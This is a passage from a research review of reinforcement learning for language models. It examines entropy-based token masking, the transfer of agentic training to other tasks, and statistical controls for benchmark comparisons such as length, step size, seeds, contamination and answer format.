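No published experiment appears to test the original claim on agents, which would mean training a model with the entropy mask and then evaluating it on agentic tasks absent from training. The closest experiments weight tokens or steps according to their entropy, without dropping any.

AEPO gives uncertain tokens more weight by multiplying each token's advantage by 1 + 0.2*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations its entropy is above the average. A token one standard deviation above the average counts 1.2 times as much as usual, and one equally far below counts 0.8 times as much. AEPO also lets some tokens contribute to the update when clipping would normally stop them. The main results combine these changes with the new branching rule, so we can't tell from them how much the weighting contributed.

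Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, did the opposite and gave uncertain steps less weight. A step here is one round of reasoning followed by an action, and its entropy is the average over its tokens. The researchers at ByteDance argue that uncertain choices already produce large gradients, which can make training unstable, while confident and correct steps produce small ones and so teach the model little. Their method, EMPG, multiplies the advantage of each step by

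exp(−k·h) / mean of exp(−k·h)

where h is the step's entropy, rescaled so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1, and k controls the strength of the effect. With k = 1, the most certain step counts about 2.7 times as much as the most uncertain one. EMPG also adds a bonus to steps after which the model is more certain.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, using 17,000 questions from five datasets. They then tested it on three of those datasets and on two that were not used in training, Musique and Bamboogle.

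| Training | In-domain average | Musique (OOD) | Bamboogle (OOD) | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 63.5 | 38.8 | 80.8 | 59.8 |
| Less weight on uncertain steps | 63.7 | 41.0 | 86.4 | 63.7 |
| Bonus for later certainty | 66.1 | 40.4 | 82.4 | 61.4 |
| Both (EMPG) | 66.6 | 41.8 | 84.8 | 63.3 |

The paper prints 63.7 as the last out-of-distribution average, but the two scores average 63.3.

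Giving uncertain steps less weight raised the out-of-distribution average by 3.9 points and the in-domain average by only 0.2. Better performance on the training tasks therefore can't explain the out-of-distribution gain, though it might explain the result of the original LiveCodeBench comparison. The finding also runs counter to the forking-token claim, since the model transferred better when it learned less from its uncertain steps.

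The evidence is still limited. Much of the gain comes from Bamboogle, where the scores are consistent with seven more correct answers on a test of 125 questions. Both unseen datasets contain factual questions that require several searches, much like the training questions, so they differ little from the training data.

The result also concerns whole steps, and a step with low average entropy can still contain a few forking tokens. The same method could therefore give less weight to a long, high-entropy step and more to a forking token inside a low-entropy one. Wang, Liu and colleagues found another difference between steps and tokens in more than 9,000 steps from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Training substantially changed the entropy even of steps that started with fairly low entropy, whereas in the original mathematics study it mostly changed the entropy of tokens that started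 with high entropy.

*ResT* (2025) also uses entropy in training agents, adjusting updates according to the average entropy of different regions of a tool-use response. It splits multi-turn tasks into single turns for training, so it is further from the setting in which an agent's earlier choices affect its later turns.

Researchers have also selected tokens by whether the agent or its tools produced them. Agents that learn by imitating recorded runs are usually trained to predict only the actions, not the tool outputs. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions to predict both. They then gave these models, and models trained to predict only actions, the same GRPO training on 2,392 other terminal tasks. One test outside the terminal domain was aider-polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing tasks in six programming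 languages.

At 4B, the model that had learned to predict tool outputs solved 13.9% of the code-editing tasks in one attempt after GRPO, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary model. Before GRPO, it had solved 1.0% and the ordinary model 1.4%. At 8B, its lead after GRPO was only 1.5 points.

The models trained on tool outputs also kept more entropy during GRPO, especially where they wrote command arguments, options and file paths. To test whether the higher entropy itself helps transfer, Zhang and colleagues raised the ordinary model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, none of its pass@k scores changed by more than 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. A small increase in temperature spreads probability over good and bad alternatives, while training on tool outputs may have taught the model which alternatives were sensible.

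### Training on coding tasks and testing on others

Agentic skills can transfer without token selection. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports the largest gains. Researchers at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 require a change to a real code repository and 700 require work in a command-line environment. Hidden tests check the results.

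The model went through the tasks about once, making eight attempts at each. The researchers trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for each response instead of one for each token. They computed the loss on everything the model wrote but not on tool outputs, and they added no entropy bonus.

The reward is the fraction of target checks that an attempt passes, or zero if the attempt breaks existing behaviour. The researchers then tested the model on six benchmarks that share no tasks with the training data.

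| Benchmark | Main difference from training | Before | After | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 | 0.029 |
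| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 | 0.089 |

Three of the six gains are not individually significant at the usual 0.05 level. The largest, on SWE-Marathon, is an increase from one to five solved tasks out of 20. The DeepSWE baseline in the table is a public score. The researchers' own run of the original model scored lower, at 26.5%, and the gain over that score would be significant (p = 0.008).

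The evidence is stronger when the benchmarks are combined. The researchers pooled five sets of tasks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one. The average gain was 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0, p = 0.0007). The gain was also significant across the three sets released after they had collected the training data (p = 0.004), so training on tasks copied from those benchmarks can't explain it. These tests account for chance differences in which tasks the model solved, but the study has only one training run, and another might produce different gains.

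The researchers conclude that a way of finishing work transferred, since the original model mostly had the necessary knowledge already. In its failed attempts at DeepSWE, the original model typically passed 86% of the target tests. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them in the specified place and passed every test.

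The trained model also did more to check its own work. In one task, it had to write a file decompressor without a working version to compare against, so it wrote a compressor to create test files. In other tasks, it tested cases from the specification that the original model had missed, or kept a list of what it must not break. It still needed fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

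This account resembles the strategy reweighting that Cheng and colleagues proposed for mathematics and code, in which training changes how often a model uses methods it already has. But the researchers behind this account focused on transcripts of tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples don't show how often its habits changed overall. They also trained with only one reward, so they can't confirm that partial credit and the penalty for breaking things produced these habits.

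All six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so this is a smaller shift than going from mathematics to agentic tasks. The paper also cites earlier work from the same group, in which a model trained on office tasks and no software engineering improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. This is a clearer change of domain, although both kinds of task require tool use over many steps.

### When agentic training makes other tasks worse

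With a smaller model and less similar tasks, agentic training can reduce performance on other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in three others. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The table shows success rates, averaged over three training runs, for a model first given some SFT on every environment except Sokoban. A plus sign marks the gain in the training environment.

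| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | +28.7 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | +35.7 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | +20.2 |

All 12 out-of-domain scores fell, so in this setting a training method that transfers better may simply lower scores less. Training on SciWorld or Sokoban lowered scores the least, and training on ALFWorld lowered them the most. Realism doesn't explain this difference, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a home.

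The researchers instead point to how much text the model must process at each step and how long its plans must be. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both, with about 2,900 and 3,100 characters per step. ALFWorld has only about 1,600 characters per step, and WebShop requires shorter plans. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and the researchers call this evidence indicative.

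The transfer ranking might also reflect how much the model improved in each training environment. ALFWorld produced the largest gain in its own environment and the worst transfer, while SciWorld produced the smallest gain and the best transfer. To check this, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained on Sokoban for longer, until the gain there reached 68.4 points, more than the gain on ALFWorld. Sokoban still ranked above ALFWorld and WebShop.

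Another experiment in the same study tested the effect of text directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall in ALFWorld, to what the model saw in half of its training attempts. This raised the average score in the other three environments from 13.3 to 17.7 after training on WebShop, but by only about one point after training on ALFWorld or Sokoban. The added details reduced the harm from training, but all three averages remained below those of the model before RL.

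Earlier SFT made the model's skills more resistant to later RL in the environments the SFT covered, but less resistant in Sokoban, which it did not cover. Models that receive the same RL could therefore transfer differently if their earlier training differed.

### What multi-turn training improves

Agentic training may mainly teach models to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO and varied how many turns the models could take during testing. The tasks were a grid game (FrozenLake), programming over several turns (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The table shows how often the 4B model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. BudgetMix, the researchers' own variant, also varies the turn limit during training.

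| Task | Quarter of turns: base | GRPO | BudgetMix | All turns: base | GRPO | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

Ordinary GRPO beat the base model on every task when all the turns were available, but with a quarter of the turns it was no better on any task and clearly worse on DeepCoder-MT.

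To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and base models in the same situations and compared their next actions. They could measure the quality of single actions only for FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT. The trained model chose the better action in just 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT ones. When the researchers inserted a mistake immediately beforehand, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After such mistakes in DeepCoder-MT, the trained model went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

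Single-response mathematics and LiveCodeBench's main task don't test this kind of recovery. The main comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' study do, but they train and test agents in the same domain, so it remains unclear whether an agent that learns to recover with one set of tools can do so with another.

The turn limit could also affect which of two training methods scores higher. For example, an entropy mask that made an agent explore more might help when the agent had enough turns to undo mistakes and hurt when it didn't. A test of the mask on unfamiliar agentic tasks would need both short and long limits to detect this.

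## Ruling out other causes of a transfer gain

If a model trained on mathematics with the entropy mask beats a full-token model at programming or at an agentic task, the choice of tokens is only one possible reason. The masked model may write longer responses, begin them in a way that suits the test, or have taken larger steps in training. Test questions may also have appeared in its training data, or the gain may be due to chance. Researchers can check for each of these, and several of the checks don't require training a new model.

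### Longer responses

A model that writes more has more room to check its work or try a second method, whatever the subject. If masking mainly lengthens responses, programming scores could rise just because the model uses more computation on each problem. Wang and colleagues found that responses were longer with the mask at all three model sizes. The figures below are averages over their six mathematics benchmarks, so they are in-distribution.

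| Model | Tokens per response, full-token training | Tokens per response, top 20% | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 5,849 | 7,227 | +1,378 | +4.10 |
| 14B | 4,752 | 7,628 | +2,876 | +2.99 |
| 8B | 4,022 | 5,508 | +1,486 | +0.53 |

Extra length doesn't raise accuracy at a fixed rate. The 14B model added twice as many tokens as the 32B model and gained less, while the 8B model wrote 37% more and gained half a point. On AIME 2024, the 8B and 32B models each added about 2,600 tokens, but the 8B model gained 1.25 points and the 32B model gained 7.71. A larger model may still benefit more from extra text, so length could explain part of the 32B model's programming gain. Testing this requires the response lengths on LiveCodeBench.

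The check that takes the least compute is to cut stored responses off at a fixed number of tokens and score them again, which tests whether longer responses explain the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* describes this test on Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Starting responses with a particular opening raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, but also raised the average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. When the researchers cut all responses at the same point, the opening still improved accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long again and lowered accuracy, so length alone could not explain the improvement.

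If a masked model keeps its lead at equal length limits, length doesn't explain the lead. But if the lead disappears, the test is inconclusive, because the lower limit may have hurt the model that usually writes longer responses, for example by cutting it off before it writes its program.

A fairer control is a full-token run in which the model learns to write responses as long as those in the masked run. Researchers could add a small length reward to the full-token run and adjust it until the two runs' average response lengths match on held-out mathematics problems. This control is also imperfect, because the extra reward may teach the model to pad its responses.

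If the length-matched run closed the gap, the mask would still have caused the gain, but by lengthening responses. Any other way of lengthening them might then work as well, so the result would be little evidence about the role of uncertain tokens.

### The size of the update

A mask can also change the effective step size, much as changing the learning rate would. A model learns more mathematics in the same number of updates if the steps are larger, but stays closer to the starting model if they are smaller, and so may forget less about programming. Either effect could raise an OOD score even if it made no difference which tokens were chosen.

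Wang and colleagues' choice to divide the masked loss by all tokens hardly shrinks the steps, because the optimiser Adam changes each weight by

η · m / (√v + δ)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing the loss by only the kept fifth of the tokens makes every gradient five times as large. Then m is five times as large, v is 25 times as large and √v is five times as large, so the step is the same as before.

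The cancellation can fail if the training code caps the length of the gradient, often at 1.0. Suppose gradient lengths range from 0.1 to 0.4 when the loss is divided by the total number of tokens. Dividing by the number of kept tokens, a fifth of the total, raises that range to 0.5 to 2.0, so the cap now shortens only the gradients longer than 1.0. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, changing the divisor affected how badly training on tokens with high attention entropy went, but training on them failed with either divisor.

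Adam also doesn't cancel differences in how consistent the gradients are. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1 in one run and alternates between 3 and −1 in another. The average gradient is 1 in both runs, but Adam divides it by √v, which is 1 in the first run and about 2.2 in the second, so the first run moves the weight more than twice as far. If low-entropy tokens contribute gradients that keep changing direction, dropping them would lengthen the effective step even at the same learning rate.

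Tuning can test this explanation. If a full-token run with half or double the learning rate matches the masked run out of distribution, the step size is a sufficient explanation. Researchers can also compare the gradient g from the selected tokens with the full-token gradient f at the same point in training:

size ratio = |g| / |f|

projection = size ratio × cosine of the angle between g and f

A gradient 1.5 times as long as the full-token gradient, with a cosine of 0.4 to it, has a projection of 0.6 onto it. The update is large, but little of it is in the full-token direction. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the gradient from random tokens matched the full gradient most closely. The gradient from tokens with low attention entropy started with a cosine of about 0.7 and drifted away, while tokens with high attention entropy gave strong gradients in unstable directions. Attention entropy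 is a different quantity from token entropy, so forking tokens would need to be measured separately.

### Chance

A benchmark score depends on which problems the benchmark contains, which responses the model happens to write, and how the particular training run turned out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for the first two together when each answer is right or wrong:

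SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of problems. The LiveCodeBench set that Wang and colleagues used has 279 problems, according to *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025). If a model solves 45% of them with one attempt each, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 279), or 3.0 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models, treated as if they had taken separate tests, is 3.0 × √2, or 4.2 points. The difference would then have to exceed 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

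Treating the tests as separate wastes information, because both models answer the same problems. A paired analysis takes the difference on each problem first, so a hard problem that both models fail no longer adds noise. The standard error becomes

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across problems. Repeated attempts help in another way, by averaging out luck in the responses. They don't reduce the uncertainty about whether these 279 problems are typical.

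How much each step helps depends on the models. The table gives the standard error, in points, of the difference between the two models' scores. It assumes that half the variance in a single score comes from differences in problem difficulty and half from chance in the response, and that the two models' true success rates on the problems have a correlation of 0.9.

| Analysis | One attempt per problem | 16 attempts per problem |
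|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Paired | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Pairing alone or repeated attempts alone removes about a quarter of the error, and the two together remove over 70%. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, where the error was about 6 points with neither step, 4 with one and 1 to 2 with both.

With a standard error of 1.2 points, an observed gap of 2.4 points is significant, but the experiment would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.4 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting whether a benchmark can detect a gap of the observed size, and found that many gaps between neighbouring models on two leaderboards were too small to detect reliably.

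A steady lead on a smoothed training curve shows that the gain isn't due to luck in individual responses. The lead may not hold on other problems, though, because every point on the curve uses the same ones. Averaging over checkpoints is still useful. In one of Sida Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on a software engineering benchmark, and by 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints.

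The programming curves from the masking experiment are smoothed. With the researchers' usual 16 responses per question, chance variation in the responses would move each point by only about half a percentage point, which is too little to need smoothing. So either they took fewer responses during training or the models' programming ability fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Smoothing hides such fluctuations, and it can't show whether a second run would end with similar scores.

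Measuring how much scores vary between training runs requires repeating the training with different random seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), models trained on programming with three seeds differed little on hard LiveCodeBench problems, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points at 32B and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7B. These scores were in-distribution, and out-of-distribution scores may vary more because training doesn't push them towards a common target. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced about twice as much variation as the usual sampling error. *What Broke & Why* therefore rejects two-point RL gains based on a single seed.

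Suppose the standard deviation between runs is one point. With a paired test and 16 attempts per problem, one run of each method gives a total standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference. Three runs of each reduce it to 1.3, and five to 1.2. Most of the remaining error comes from the limited number of problems. In the robotics-style simulations in *CRAX* (2026), adding runs beyond five also helped little on most tasks. On two tasks, three runs happened to give such similar results that their error range was narrower than that of 20 runs, so using only three can give false confidence.

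The choice of checkpoint can also create a gap. If a researcher tests ten checkpoints of equal true ability, each with independent noise of one point, the best will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Doubling the noise doubles this overestimate, so picking the checkpoint with the best test score favours the less stable method. Always using the last checkpoint avoids this bias, but the result depends on where each run happened to stop. Averaging over the last few checkpoints is steadier. In the quick experiment in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, averaging over the last five widened full-token training's lead over random-token training from 0.95 points to 1.53.

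### Memorised benchmarks and random rewards

A benchmark score can also rise because training helps a model recall problems from its pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward checks, summarises a test in which models were given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improves when rewards are assigned at random. A response is then as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so training shouldn't teach the model which answers are correct. The review reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

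*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed the unreliable results to contamination, meaning test problems in the training data. It also found that putting questions in the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so part of a gain after training may just be the model adapting to the format.

Other researchers doubt that memorisation is the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training questions were not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It says that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. This matters for masking, which also changes entropy and removes some of the tokens that clipping would affect. Another proposed explanation is that clipping strengthens Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in a code-like style. A third emphasises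 the strength of the starting model, since random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* adds evidence that the model's earlier training matters, and shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from the later mid-training stage, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The results differed, and because the same responses were rewarded in both cases, the difference had to come from the models.

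Contamination is a weaker explanation for a gap between two methods than for a high score. The masked and full-token models start from the same base model and have seen the same problems, so memorisation should help both. It would explain the gap only if the mask made recall easier, which is possible. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, after the last of the LiveCodeBench problems in the original comparison, so it could have been trained on them.

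Jain and colleagues dated the LiveCodeBench problems, so the test can be repeated on newer ones. The next release covers February to May 2025, so some of its problems still predate Qwen3. It also has only 131 problems, which would raise the paired standard error with 16 attempts from 1.2 to 1.8 points under the assumptions above. A fully uncontaminated test would need more months of problems.

Random rewards can also serve as a control. If a masked model still beats a full-token model at programming when both train with random rewards, the gap can't come from learning which answers are correct.

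### Response style and answer format

A small change to the start of a model's answer can affect its score as much as RL does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of MATH-500 problems when it generated its own opening and 78% when the researchers supplied the first two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". A version trained with RL scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

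The researchers used only mathematics problems to choose these openings, selecting the openings after which the model's answers agreed most often. Olmo's chosen opening also raised its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. That gain looks like transfer from mathematics to code, although the model's weights had not changed. Qwen3-14B's HumanEval score stayed about the same.

The effect comes from associations in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. When the researchers retrained the model with "okay" replaced by "chicken", starting a response with "Chicken" raised the MATH-500 score to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% in a model retrained on the unedited data.

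RL raised the probability of the helpful openings from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. If a model has several plausible ways to begin a response, an entropy mask would probably keep the opening while dropping most of the rest. The opening would then make up a larger share of the update than in full-token training, so the masked model might adopt a useful style sooner.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller effect of openings on hard mathematics problems. Giving the base model the trained model's opening recovered part of the gain from RL, and the trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, more than half of the gain. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect in the models they are comparing, which they can do by giving the masked and full-token models the same opening and sampling again. If the programming gap closes, the gap came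 from how the responses began.

The program that extracts a model's answer can also exaggerate a gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same stored outputs with extractors copied from public code, most of which look first for an answer inside a box command, and with a single extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. On one set of science questions, RL appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points with extractors that looked only in the box, but by 9.8 points with the broader extractor. The base model had often given the right answer in an ordinary sentence, which the box-only extractors missed.

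Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, 82% of the apparent gain came from a change of format. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%. But for Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, a setup closer to the original masking experiment, Lyu found a format share of 2.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%.

These tests compared RL models with base models and did not include programming. Two models trained with the same boxed-answer prompt should differ less in format than an RL model and its base model. Still, a model that has practised putting numbers in boxes may present a program in a form that the test software can't parse. Rescoring the stored outputs with a second parser would reveal this problem, as would reporting how often each model produced a program that could run.

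### A design that separates the causes

Researchers could test whether emphasising uncertain tokens causes transfer by training four versions of a model on the same mathematics problems for the same number of steps.

| Training | Difference from full-token training | If it matches the high-entropy run on OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full-token | None | The mask does not improve transfer |
| High-entropy 20% | Entropy mask | – |
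| Random 20% | Random mask, redrawn for every batch | The choice of tokens does not matter |
| Length-matched | Small reward for length | Longer responses could explain the gain |

Qwen3-14B-Base is a sensible first model, since the mask gave it a sizeable gain in mathematics and it takes less compute to train than the 32B model. The second should come from another family, because mathematics training affected programming performance differently in Qwen and Gemma. One option is an Olmo base model, whose training data is public, so researchers could search it for the test problems. Both models need training questions they can sometimes solve, or they will learn little.

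The experiment takes 24 training runs with three seeds per version, or 40 with five. Before these begin, the learning rate should be chosen from a few short full-token runs, using mathematics scores alone, so that the mask doesn't look better only because the baseline is badly tuned. The plan should also fix the number of steps and the checkpoint rule, such as the average of the last five checkpoints.

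Two recent studies follow parts of this procedure. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, from Surge AI, chose the final checkpoint in advance, tuned no settings on the benchmarks and reported every benchmark it ran, but it included only one training run. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents with three RL seeds per method and scored the final checkpoint of every run. Its own method led by an average of 5.0 points out of distribution, and the worst run of that method beat the best run of ordinary RL. All the runs began from one fine-tuned model, so the spread between them doesn't include variation from fine-tuning.

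The coding test should use problems newer than the two base models and the RL data. About 280 problems with 16 attempts each would give roughly the precision calculated above.

The agentic test should also be new, and it should run every model in the same harness with both short and long turn limits. It must be easy enough for the models to solve some tasks. Even the trillion-parameter model in the Surge AI study solved almost nothing on Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 before its agentic training, so a 14B model trained on mathematics would probably score zero whichever tokens it had learned from. Researchers could choose simpler tasks and give partial credit, as that study's training reward did.

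The main comparison should pair the high-entropy and random-mask runs by problem, because they differ only in which tokens the mask keeps. Plotting programming scores against mathematics scores throughout training would show whether the high-entropy run still leads when both runs are equally good at mathematics. Researchers can then cut the responses to equal lengths, supply a shared opening and score the outputs with a second reader, all without further training.

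If runs vary by one point, as assumed earlier, three seeds would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap in programming scores of about 3.7 points, and five seeds would give the same chance of detecting a gap of about 3.3. To detect a smaller gap, adding problems would help more than adding seeds.
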